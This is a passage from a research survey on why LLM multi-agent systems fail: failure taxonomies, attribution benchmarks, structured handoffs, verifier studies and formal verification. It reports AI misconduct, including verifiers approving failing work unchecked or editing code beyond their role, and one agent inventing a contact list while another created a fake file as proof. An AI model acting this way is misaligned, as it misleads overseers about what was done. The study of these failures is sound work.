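| Action does not match the agent's own reasoning | Between agents | 13.2 |
| Incorrect verification | Verification | 9.1 |
| No verification, or incomplete verification | Verification | 8.2 |
| Drifting away from the task | Between agents | 7.4 |
| Failing to ask for clarification | Between agents | 6.8 |
| Loss of conversation history | System design | 2.8 |
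| Unexpected restart of the conversation | Between agents | 2.2 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Between agents | 1.9 |
| Withholding information | Between agents | 0.85 |

The last figure, 0.85 per cent, looks surprisingly low. An audit of messages between agents, made for a system called AgentAsk, put data gaps at 29.1 per cent. The two figures measure different things, because MAST labels whole runs, while a message audit examines every handoff, including those whose gaps never affect the result. MAST's 14 shares add up to about 100 per cent, so 0.85 per cent appears to be a share of all recorded failures.

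The definitions differ too. In MAST, withholding means that an agent had important information and did not pass it on, but a message can also have a gap because the sender never had the information. MAST also divides similar symptoms among several modes. In one of its examples, an agent that handles phone services does not tell its supervisor what format a username must have, and the logins keep failing. Cemri and colleagues use this to illustrate withholding, but the supervisor also failed to ask for clarification. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that agents usually pass on what others need.

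The shares also depend on which systems the researchers chose. Most of the runs used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. The paper's own classification covers agents with private information and separate principals (the people or organisations they act for). Some MAST modes have no counterpart in that classification, while others appear in a more severe form, such as distorting the scope of a delegated task.

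Classifying failures can still guide repairs. ChatDev simulates a software company, and its agents often made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal, success on a set of programming problems rose by 15.6 per cent with the same underlying model.

### The decisive step

A developer with one failed run needs to know which step to fix. Automated failure attribution gives the trace to a program, usually a language model, which has to identify the responsible component and step. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025 with 184 failed runs, set the usual target. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, if everything before it stayed the same and everything after it could change. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure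 Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as

i* = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 },

where τ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the run with step i corrected, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies the right component, and step accuracy the share in which it identifies the exact step.

Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, describe a run in which the task was to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. Adding a checker to their example gives this trace:

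| Step | Component | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the two birthplaces that are farthest apart |
| 2 | Program | Braintree and Honolulu (correct) |
| 3 | Analyst | "The program found Honolulu and Quincy" |
| 4 | Checker | Accepts the analyst's report and forwards it |
| 5 | Writer | Answers "Honolulu and Quincy" |

The analyst made the error at step 3, and the user sees it two handoffs later, at step 5. Correcting step 4 or step 5 would also rescue the run, but step 3 is the earliest step where a correction would do so. A method that blames the writer gets both the agent and the step wrong. If the analyst had acted again later, a method that chose that later step would score on agent accuracy but not on step accuracy.

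Benchmarks can differ on which step caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch an error, the run can still recover until that component misses it, so the decisive step is the missed check rather than the original error.

### From 2025 to 2026

In the original Who&When study, the best methods identified the step that caused the failure in 25.5 per cent of runs from automatically assembled teams and 8.8 per cent of runs from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Choosing a step at random would be correct about 19 and 4 per cent of the time, respectively. The Magentic-One runs are harder because they are longer, with up to 130 steps.

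Researchers have since tried several approaches. *AgenTracer* trains a small model on failures whose causes are known, because its developers either injected the fault or found it by replaying the run with corrections. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, traces how an error spreads, and BLADE audits how agents use information. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), recent models simply received the trace and a question. The table shows step accuracy:

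| Method | Automatically assembled teams (%) | Hand-designed system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in the 2025 study | 25.5 | 8.8 |
| AgenTracer | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| BLADE | 54.0 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted directly | 42.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted directly | 50.8 | 25.0 |
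| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4 | 35.7 |

The table suggests that better models have produced roughly as much progress as elaborate methods built around older ones, but it does not establish which method is best. The percentages for the directly prompted models are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so one more correct answer on the hand-designed runs would add 3.6 points. Combining better models with elaborate methods doesn't necessarily help. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA on three newer open-weight models, its accuracy on the automatically assembled teams was only about 40 per cent.

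Identifying the component that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1 per cent of the hand-designed runs, more than twice as often as it named the right step. A developer who relies on it will usually open the right agent's log but often start reading at the wrong step.

Some models' internal activity contains more information about the failing step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models as they read the traces. With Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the failing step in 47.6 per cent of the runs from automatically assembled teams, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the classifier's training on labelled traces from the same benchmark, which the prompted model did not have. Similarly, a classifier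 could read the right object from the internal activity of the robots that went for the wrong one.

### Tracing an error through the run

EMFA first derives success criteria from the user's request alone and finds the step where the failure becomes visible. A language model then identifies which steps used information from which earlier steps. EMFA follows these links back from the visible failure and drops the steps that had no bearing on it. Next, the model goes through the remaining steps in order and marks where an error enters, passes through unchanged, changes form or gets corrected. In the trace above, it should mark an error entering at step 3 and passing through steps 4 and 5.

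This does not cover agents that keep repeating an unsuccessful action, since no wrong fact has to pass between them, so EMFA searches for such loops separately. Each search contributes at most two candidates, and the model judges which correction would have made the run succeed. Without the loop search, step accuracy fell from 50.0 to 33.3 per cent on automatically assembled teams but barely changed on the hand-designed system. EMFA never reruns anything, so its final choice is a prediction about what a correction would have done.

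BLADE focuses on handoffs. A link between two steps shows where information came from, but not whether the receiving agent used it properly. Step 3 depends on step 2 and step 5 depends on step 4, but only the handoff from step 2 to step 3 introduced the false answer.

For each step, BLADE asks a model which earlier step it most probably depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. It then audits the handoffs from at most two likely sources. The model chooses among nine labels, which fall into three groups:

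- The agent used the source faithfully, did not use it, or left too little evidence to tell.
- The agent may have introduced an error, for example by misreading the source or by treating an unverified claim as fact.
- The agent passed on an existing error or repaired one.

Finally, the model reads the whole trace together with these findings and chooses the decisive step, which may be one that the audit did not flag. In the example, the audit could reasonably flag both the analyst for misreading the result and the checker for accepting it unverified, so the findings alone might not identify the decisive step.

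Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs in five groups. Its average step accuracy was 57.6 per cent, compared with 52.0 per cent when the same model read the traces without an audit. Links between steps helped little on their own and slightly lowered accuracy on one group. Adding the audit findings raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four groups where they tested this. When they attached the links and findings to the wrong pairs of steps, most of the gain disappeared. The whole exercise cost about $1.90. But on the hand-designed Who&When runs, a plain binary search through the trace matched BLADE's accuracy of 31.0 per cent.

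### Injected errors and natural ones

Three of the five groups come from *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failures with known causes. *Who&When Pro* replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. This identifies the cause more reliably than an expert's opinion does, but injected errors are much easier to find than natural ones. BLADE located 80.9 per cent of the injected errors in runs of Magentic-One, compared with 31.0 per cent of the natural failures from the same framework. The natural runs also include much longer traces, which may account for part of the gap.

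The audit findings were also less informative on natural failures. A step that the audit flagged as introducing an error was the decisive one 59.5 per cent of the time in the injected Magentic-One runs, compared with 11.9 per cent on Who&When. Most flagged steps in natural runs were therefore harmless, repaired later or not the earliest cause.

Injecting an error can also leave traces that show where it is. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a ledger of the instructions it gives. In 636 of 811 runs, exactly one message differed from its ledger entry, and that message was the injected error. Guo and colleagues removed the ledger entries before testing, but a method that uses the original files could score well simply by comparing messages with the ledger, without analyzing the task.

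### A rule that reads nothing

Even without such a leak, a method can score well without any understanding of the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always chooses the last step. On three sets of failures from τ-bench, where agents handle simulated airline and retail customers, the rule was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time.

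It did so well because of how the failures were labeled. Most of these agents failed by giving up before the task was done. To look for a decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif applied the correct actions after each point in the run and checked whether the database could still reach the required state. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that made this impossible. The others were labeled, by convention, at the point where the agent gave up, which is normally the end of the run. On the failures with a verified decisive step, rules based on position did little better than chance.

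A capable judge can also score poorly because its definition of the decisive step differs from the one used for the labels. Mistral-24B found the labelled step in 41 per cent of one set of airline runs. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose to 85 per cent.

They propose reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that uses position alone:

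L = step accuracy − accuracy of the best positional rule.

On Who&When, always choosing the first step scores about 16 per cent for the automatically assembled teams, and always choosing the last step scores about 12 per cent for the hand-designed system. EMFA scores about 34 and 21 points higher, respectively, so the step's position does not explain its results. The 2025 study's best score on the hand-designed runs was 8.8 per cent, which is worse than always choosing the last step.

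### Whether there is one cause

A deeper objection is that many failures have no single decisive step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. The experts differed partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. If one expects an agent to search the web first and another accepts writing code, they will disagree about whether the decision to write code was a mistake.

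In and colleagues conclude that language models had looked weak at attributing failures because benchmarks allowed only one correct answer. They rank steps by how many experts marked them and score models on how well they reproduce that ranking. On runs from a hand-designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. Combining models from different families raised the score to as much as 0.50.

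These scores give partial credit, so they do not show that the models are good at finding the decisive step. The experts also disagreed partly because they were asked for all contributing steps and were not given a definition of a correct strategy. Chen and colleagues removed some of the ambiguity by defining the decisive step for their annotators, who agreed considerably more, though not completely. Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is also perfect agreement, was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the component.

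Randomness also makes the decisive step hard to identify. The formula for that step assumes that a correction determines whether the run succeeds, but an agent that samples its outputs may succeed or fail from the same point. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) therefore measures how the chance of success changes as a run proceeds. That chance did not drop at 9 of the 12 tested steps that a model had blamed, or at 5 of the 10 that a person had blamed. The agent also failed 28 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts, so it may have had little chance on those tasks from the start, leaving no decisive step to locate.

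Different models also often identify different steps as the mistake. In the same study, three judges from different model families chose the same step in only 3 of 57 traces. Judges based on GPT-6 reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of those mistakes may have been real but harmless. Even so, a model finding fault with a step is not enough to show that the step caused a failure.

A ranked list of possible causes is often more useful for fixing a system than a single answer. In the example about birthplaces, the developer could make the analyst quote the program's output, or have the checker compare the report with that output. The second change might also catch errors by other agents, even though the analyst is at fault under the usual definition.

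### What has to be in the log

Who&When's traces contain what each agent wrote but not the prompts and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21 per cent of its 184 cases cannot be reliably attributed without those inputs. If a subagent deletes a file that the user wanted to keep, its output alone does not show whether the orchestrator left out the instruction to keep it or the subagent ignored that instruction.

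The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures, each with full inputs and outputs, tool results and a description of the system. An agent that could search all of this found the decisive step 30 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 19 per cent without the inputs, 23 per cent without the system description and 17 per cent without either. Its accuracy at identifying the agent responsible fell less, from 66 to 54 per cent. The searching agent was also given the correct answer to the task, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have.

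Different handoff failures call for different records:

| Question | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Did the sender have the decision and pass it on? | The sender's complete input and output |
| Did the decision reach the receiver in full? | The exact text the receiver got, after any filtering or compaction |
| Did it affect the receiver's action? | A saved state from which to repeat the step with the decision altered |
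| Was the report back to the sender true? | Raw tool results and the state of the files or database |
| Which component should have caught the error? | Each component's instructions, tools and role |

Chen and colleagues collected most of this without changing the agents, by placing a small program between them and the model provider to copy every request and response. Each entry needs a step number and the component's identity. Entries for tool calls also need the arguments, status and results.

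Users of closed products may not have access to such records. Cemri and colleagues could check whether Manus, a commercial agent platform, completed its tasks, but they could not classify its failures because full traces were unavailable. The records in the case of Summer Yue's deleted email were also incomplete, because the summary was missing.

Answering the third question in the table requires rerunning the system with altered input, as in the plan-erasure tests on robots. TraceElephant includes working copies of its systems for such reruns. Rerunning from suspect steps raised average step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. But a logged run cannot always be repeated. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replay reconstructed only 70 of 94 recorded runs.

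## Catching a bad handoff while the system is running

A system can check a handoff before the receiving component acts on it, whereas tracing a failure afterward is too late to stop an email from being sent or a file from being lost. A program can check the form of the handoff record, a model can query the sender about it, or a verifier can judge the resulting work. Each check catches only errors that are detectable from the information it receives.

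### Records with required fields

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends that agents use structured handoffs instead of free prose. It describes a schema that specifies the fields a record must have and the type of value each may hold. A program rejects any record that does not fit the schema.

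In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights near a conference venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot used a form instead, the booking agent would see that the two fields were empty, and would stop and ask.

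For the executor that emails approved summaries to clients, a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Send summary 214, version 3, to the client | Both numbers are present |
| Owner | Email agent | The name is on the list of agents |
| Status | Approved, not sent | The value is a permitted one |
| Precondition | The reviewer has approved the version to be sent | The field is not empty |
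| Evidence | Approval A-88 | The number has the right format |
| If the precondition fails | Do not send; ask the reviewer | The field is not empty |
| Acknowledgement | "Received. I may send version 3 only with the reviewer's approval." | The owner has replied |

The acknowledgement lets the orchestrator distinguish a lost message from a slow agent. Repeating the precondition may also expose a misreading. But an agent may acknowledge a condition and still ignore it, as in the vendor-summary case.

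Suppose the reviewer approved version 2, somebody then edited the summary, and the orchestrator entered version 3 in the record. The record is false, but the program accepts it because every field is filled in and every value has the right form. The authorisation checks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* prevented nearly all forbidden actions despite damaged records, but they would not help here because they checked the record for an approval, and this record has one.

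In one experiment, *Facts Without Rules* measured the effect of a false field in a handoff record. The field listed the audiences allowed to see the sensitive information. When the researchers derived this list from the correct answers, the receiving agent leaked nothing in 48 test cases with either of the two main models. When they corrupted the list but kept the same format, the agent leaked in 44 of 48 cases, as many as with no restriction. This may explain why typed handoffs did not reliably beat free text in other tests, where a model had to fill in the fields itself.

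A correct entry can also mislead if two organisations define the field differently. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. One company's agent might use "authorised" to mean that a manager has agreed to a payment, while another's uses it to mean that the bank may release the money. The schema cannot detect this, so Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations agree on definitions before their agents exchange records.

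### Measured effects of structured records

Reid and colleagues call structured handoffs one of the most valuable technical measures available. Their main evidence is how often agents misunderstand each other, which doesn't show how much structured handoffs help.

The benchmark of task takeover by Li and colleagues offers a more direct test. In 739 synthetic tasks, a model had to continue a conversation, a series of tool calls or a report on coding work that another model had begun. They gave GPT-5.4 the same tasks with five kinds of context:

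| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met (%) | Tasks with every requirement met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3 | 42.8 |
| Recent transcript | 89.7 | 44.7 |
| Structured record | 92.8 | 52.1 |
| Full history | 94.5 | 57.9 |
| Correct target state | 98.3 | 85.3 |

For each task, the summary, transcript and structured record had the same length limit. The comparison slightly favours the structured record, because the limit cut some summaries short and the model writing the record had the names of the required output fields in the coding tasks. On the 429 tasks with neither problem, the structured record's lead over prose in average score shrank from 5.4 to 3.0 points.

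The gap between the last two rows is much larger. The full history contained every earlier exchange, but GPT-5.4 still had to work out what was settled and what remained to be done. When Li and colleagues gave it that information directly, the share of fully correct tasks rose by 27 points. A structured record can save the receiver some of this work if its writer has understood the state correctly.

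Structured records improved agents' reports more than their actions. Across six receiving models, correct reporting of completed actions rose from 77.3 per cent with the recent transcript to 87.3 per cent with the structured record. The share of cases with the right number of updates barely changed, at 95.5 and 95.3 per cent. In 19 tasks, both kinds of context plainly showed that an address update was complete. The models repeated the update in 2 of 114 continuations with the structured record and in none with the transcript. Both repetitions happened on the same task, so this failure is rare, but a record of finished work does not always stop an agent from repeating it.

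The benefit also depends on what counts as success. Under the benchmark's usual requirements, the structured record raised the share of fully correct tasks for all six models. When Li and colleagues also required the order's status to match in one more field, only GPT-5.4 still gained. The other five did worse with the structured record, although for four of them the difference could be due to chance.

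In software repair, the usefulness of notes with fixed fields seems to depend on when the handoff happens. KC and Budathoki found that such notes gave a Qwen successor no advantage over the bare repository when the handoff came after the first edit, but raised its solved rate by 6.7 percentage points when it came after the first test result, which the notes could then include. Notes in free prose did almost as well, raising the rate by 5.3 points.

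### Asking a question before the work continues

A schema covers only the details its designer anticipated. AgentAsk, a system by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), instead places a small language model at every handoff. The model reads the message and may send one of the agents a short question before the work continues.

To learn what such a model should look for, Lin and colleagues had annotators examine the messages between agents in 824 execution logs. Agreement between the annotators was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. They sorted the errors into four types:

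| Error | Share in the audit (%) | Example | Whom AgentAsk usually asks | Settled by one question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong value, unit or structure | 36.8 | An agent takes a quarter of a whole book instead of a quarter of the unread pages | The sender | 75.4 |
| Data gap: a missing detail | 29.1 | A plan for a text function omits what to do when the text is empty | The sender | 82.5 |
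| Referential drift: one name comes to stand for different things | 27.3 | An agent confuses the numbers of eggs that two people found in two rounds | The sender | 58.3 |
| Capability gap: the agent lacks the skill for the step | 6.8 | An "economist" agent, asked how much a tree has grown, answers "2 years" | An agent better suited to the step | 49.5 |

At each handoff, AgentAsk receives the user's question or the current subgoal, the names of the sender and receiver, the message, and some of the recent exchange. It then decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to ask. Its instructions list warning signs such as mismatched units, missing identifiers and ambiguous pronouns. They also list reasons not to ask, such as when the missing value is obvious from context, would not affect the result, or is easy for the next agent to correct.

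In the book example, a student reads a third of 120 pages on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. The sender calculates Tuesday's reading as a quarter of all 120 pages and is about to report that 50 are left. AgentAsk asks whether "one quarter" refers to the remainder, and the sender corrects its answer to 60.

Lin and colleagues trained AgentAsk in two stages. A stronger model first labelled logged handoffs with the question it would ask, if any, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then taught the small model when a question was worth its cost. The main reward at each handoff was

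r = +1 if AgentAsks's question settled the matter, −1 if it had to ask again, and 0 if it did not ask.

Other terms penalised frequent questions and rewarded the correct output format, and the correctness of the final answer counted for more as training went on. The rewards at each handoff accounted for most of the improvement in one framework. Its agents solved 79.0 per cent of a set of programming problems without AgentAsk and 83.6 per cent with it, but only 79.7 per cent when Lin and colleagues trained AgentAsk on the final answer alone.

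A matter counts as settled when AgentAsk determines that no further question is needed. The last column of the table therefore shows how often AgentAsk accepted the reply. The corrected message may have been right less often.

Lin and colleagues added the whole AgentAsk system to four existing multi-agent frameworks and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the framework. When they repeated the tests with different random settings, the gains were 2.6 to 3.3 points.

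The paper's headline gain of "up to 4.69%" comes from using GPT-5 instead of the small model to ask the questions. In the three frameworks with detailed cost figures, GPT-5 added between 18 and 44 per cent to the cost. The small model added between 3 and 10 per cent, consistent with the paper's claim that its extra cost stays under 10 per cent. But the delay it added exceeded 10 per cent in 5 of the 15 combinations of framework and benchmark, and reached 19 per cent in one.

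The gains depend on which model asks the questions. In one framework, AgentAsk raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 4.1 points, while GPT-4o-mini, the model that also ran the agents, raised it by only 0.6 when it asked the questions instead. Another useful control would be to have each sender recheck its message without being asked a specific question, since rechecking alone might have caught the mistake about the book.

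AgentAsk can miss an omission that leaves no trace in the message. For example, the instruction "send the summary" doesn't show that a reviewer must approve the summary first. The agents themselves also answer AgentAsk's questions, so a mistaken agent can repeat its mistake. If AgentAsk asked the orchestrator which version the reviewer had approved, the orchestrator would answer "version 3" again. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit for errors that originate inside an agent, such as hallucinations.

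### Separating the planner, executor and verifier

A verifier can examine the work as well as the messages about it. *TeamBench*, published in May 2026, tests how well language models do this in software and data tasks. Many multi-agent systems assign roles only through instructions, so a verifier can quietly repair the executor's code and then approve its own repair. *TeamBench* prevents this by running each role in a separate container, an isolated computing environment with its own permissions:

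| Role | Full requirements | Files being worked on | Other permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Can read | No access | Can send messages |
| Executor | No access; receives a short brief | Can read and edit | Can run commands and write test logs |
| Verifier | Can read | Can read only | Can read the test logs, send feedback and issue the verdict |

No single role can read the full requirements, change the files and approve the result. A separate program that the agents cannot see then grades the work.

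Enforcing the roles with containers changed the agents' behaviour but had little effect on their pass rate. In a comparison on 25 tasks, teams passed 42.7 per cent of runs when only their instructions separated the roles and 40.5 per cent when containers did, not a significant difference. But verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times without enforcement and 72 times with it, a change that the pass rate alone would not have shown.

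Separating the roles also lets developers follow information from one role to the next. *TeamBench* searched 792 runs for critical terms from the requirements. On average, 79 per cent of these terms appeared in the planner's messages, but only 24 per cent appeared in the commands the executor ran and the output it received.

The 24 per cent figure is a lower bound on what reached the executor, because the executor can use information without repeating it. If the planner forbids changes to the file "legacy_auth", an executor that obeys may never mention the file. It may also implement a requirement correctly under a different name. The real loss is therefore smaller than the gap between 79 and 24 per cent, though these data do not show by how much.

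### How often verifiers approved failing work

The largest test of verifiers in *TeamBench* used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini in every possible combination of roles. This produced 2,025 runs, of which 1,083 had both a verdict and a grade:

| | Verifier approved | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Work passed the grader | 285 | 20 |
| Work failed the grader | 384 | 394 |

Verifiers approved 49.4 per cent of the failing submissions and rejected 6.6 per cent of the passing ones. As a result, 57 per cent of all approvals were for failing submissions, while 95 per cent of rejections were correct. A developer could therefore learn much more from a rejection than from an approval. In *LADDER*, by contrast, the robot verifier's more common mistake was rejecting finished work.

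The other 942 runs had no valid verdict, because of software errors, timeouts or verifiers that had not finished. If all of them count as failing submissions that the verifier rejected, the false-approval rate falls to 384 out of 1,720, or 22.3 per cent. This figure suits a system that blocks everything without explicit approval, but such a system would also block any good work among those 942 runs.

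Some apparent false approvals may be errors by the grading program. But on tasks whose grading programs had passed additional checks, verifiers still approved 38.7 per cent of the failing submissions, so grading errors are unlikely to explain most of the false approvals.

The rate ranged from 36 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini to 60 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 77 per cent for Gemini-3 Flash. The developers read the records of all 384 false approvals. They found that Haiku 4.5 often approved work without opening the executor's evidence, and that Gemini-3 Flash often repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete without checking the work against the requirements. In other cases, the verifier tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it.

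Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier without explicit criteria will approve almost anything. Explicit criteria were not enough in *TeamBench*, where the verifiers had the full requirements and instructions to check every one and approve the work only if it satisfied them all. A developer could also have a program reject any approval that does not cite evidence for each requirement.

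The verifiers also could not run the code, so they had to read it and rely on the executor's test logs. A verifier that can run its own tests, as Anthropic suggests for programming, might do much better.

In a small pilot study with the same division of roles, people also approved work that failed the developers' later grading. The person acting as verifier approved the result in all 11 sessions with human teams, but none of the results passed every check. The grading could not fully reproduce one of the tests, so some of these results may have been correct.

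### Why removing the verifier raised scores

In a separate experiment on 155 tasks, Gemini-3 Flash filled every role. Removing the verifier raised the team's average partial score by 5.5 points.

The verifier probably lowered the score by prompting unnecessary changes when it objected. False approvals alone cannot explain the drop, because approving bad work leaves it unchanged, and the score should then be the same as without a verifier. In one task, based on a real bug in the Django web framework, the executor had written a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier requested an extra safeguard, and the executor broke an existing test while adding it. The team scored 0.25 with the verifier and 0.33 without it.

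The choice of model probably made the effect larger. In the test with mixed roles, Gemini-3 Flash rejected 18.6 per cent of passing work, compared with 3.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini and none for Haiku 4.5. Other teams did better with a verifier. On the main leaderboard's 90 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 37.8 per cent with a verifier and 33.3 per cent without one.

Repeated objections can also keep a team from finishing. Anthropic recommends limiting the number of revisions, after which the system asks a person or returns its best attempt with a warning.

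### When a team did better than one agent

Over the same 155 tasks, the full team scored on average only 0.5 points higher than a single agent with all the permissions, which is not a significant difference. *TeamBench* also divided the tasks into five equal groups according to the single agent's score. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent in the group where the single agent did worst, and 8.8 points higher in the next group. In the other three groups, the team scored between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower.

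*TeamBench* attributes the losses to verifiers intervening in work that was already nearly right. In one task where a team helped, a program written in several languages would not build, and only the requirements stated which of three file layouts was correct. The single agent spent most of its time on the wrong part and scored 0.45. In the team, the planner passed along the correct layout, the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the final version scored 1.00.

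However, part of the overall pattern may be regression to the mean. The developers grouped the tasks by the single agent's score and then compared the team's score with that same score. A task on which the single agent happened to do badly is likely to fall into the lowest group, where almost any second attempt would look like an improvement. The reverse happens in the highest group.

Teamwork also explains little of some models' gains on the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points as a team to reach 27.8 per cent, but it passed just as many tasks working alone without the full requirements. Haiku 4.5 did slightly better alone in that condition (31.1 per cent) than as a team (28.9 per cent). Neither model needed a planner or a verifier to overcome whatever held it back when it had full access.

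### Checking the record against its source

A check that uses only the email record cannot distinguish approval of version 3 from approval of version 2, because the record may be the same in both cases. By Moses's principle, the check needs information that differs between the two cases, such as the entry for A-88 in the reviewer's approval system.

Reid and colleagues describe an incident that shows how a record can come to replace its source. In mid-2025, agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event. One of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, running on Claude Sonnet, to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a name that suggested an exported mailing list, instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four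 days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

Checking only that the file existed would not have caught the error, but opening it or asking where the 93 names had come from would have. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with their origin, so that agents can distinguish what another agent generated from what a person or program has verified.

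The right source depends on the claim. An approval can be checked in the approver's system, a finished repair by running the tests again, and a limit on what an agent may do against the user's original request. The verifiers in *TeamBench* had the original requirements, so they could notice if the planner had left something out. But their evidence that the program worked came partly from the executor's logs, and they could not run the tests themselves.

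Checking the source takes time and may require access to private data. The source can also change after the check, for example if the reviewer withdraws an approval while the email is waiting to go out. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking authority at each sensitive action, especially after a delay or a handoff.

They also warn that a verifier may share the blind spots of the agents it checks. They cite a study of more than 350 language models. When two of those models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A program that looks up A-88 does not share those blind spots, but it can confirm only what the approval system contains.

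Developers can test such checks by introducing faults on purpose, as Reid and colleagues suggest for handoffs in general. In the email example, a developer could change the version number in the record and leave the approval system unchanged. The schema check would still accept the record, while a working source check would stop the email.

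## How far each kind of component, and the whole, can be verified

Introducing faults tests a check only against the faults a developer has thought of. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. To prove something about a component, developers need a specification (an exact statement of what the component must do) and a description of the component that a program can analyse. Components differ greatly in both respects:

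| Component | What developers can specify | What they can show | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic plan | The conditions and effects of each action, and the goal | The plan reaches the goal in the model | Differences between the model and the world |
| Conventional code | Required outputs, or errors that must never occur | Proof for every permitted input | Requirements missing from the specification |
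| Small neural controller | Permitted outputs for a range of inputs | Proof, or an input that breaks the rule | Errors in the inputs themselves |
| Learned perception | Stable labels under small image changes, or limits on error | Proof for some small changes, tests for the rest | What makes something a pedestrian |
| Language-model planner, free-text handoff | Format, permitted actions, some requirements | Mostly test results | Whether the text means what the sender intended |

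### Checking a plan step by step

A symbolic plan is a list of actions in a formal notation. A model of the world states what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Suppose a robot with an empty gripper has to move a carrot from a table into a closed drawer.

| Step | Required beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the drawer | Gripper empty, drawer closed | Drawer open |
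| 2. Pick up the carrot | Gripper empty, carrot on the table | Carrot in the gripper |
| 3. Put the carrot in the drawer | Carrot in the gripper, drawer open | Carrot in the drawer, gripper empty |

A checking program starts from the initial state, confirms the conditions for step 1, updates the state and moves on to step 2. All three steps pass, and the final state satisfies the goal. If the planner had put step 2 first, the program would reject the plan at "open the drawer", because the gripper would already be holding the carrot. The check takes a single pass through the plan, even if finding the plan took hours. It works equally well on a plan written by a language model.

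The guarantee applies only within the model. If a bowl blocks the real drawer and the model has no condition about obstacles, the program will accept a plan that the robot cannot carry out. It will also accept the plan if perception has wrongly reported that the drawer is closed and the gripper is empty. A correct plan has no effect if the executor ignores it, as Xie and colleagues' first executor largely did.

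### Proving conventional code correct

Each instruction in a conventional program has a defined effect, so developers can prove what the whole program does. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, published proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

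*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes a project that started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's Claude model turned each test into a formal specification and then wrote a proof that the compiled code met it. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, an unreliable model can write the proofs because the checker rejects invalid ones, so nobody has to read the 180 million lines.

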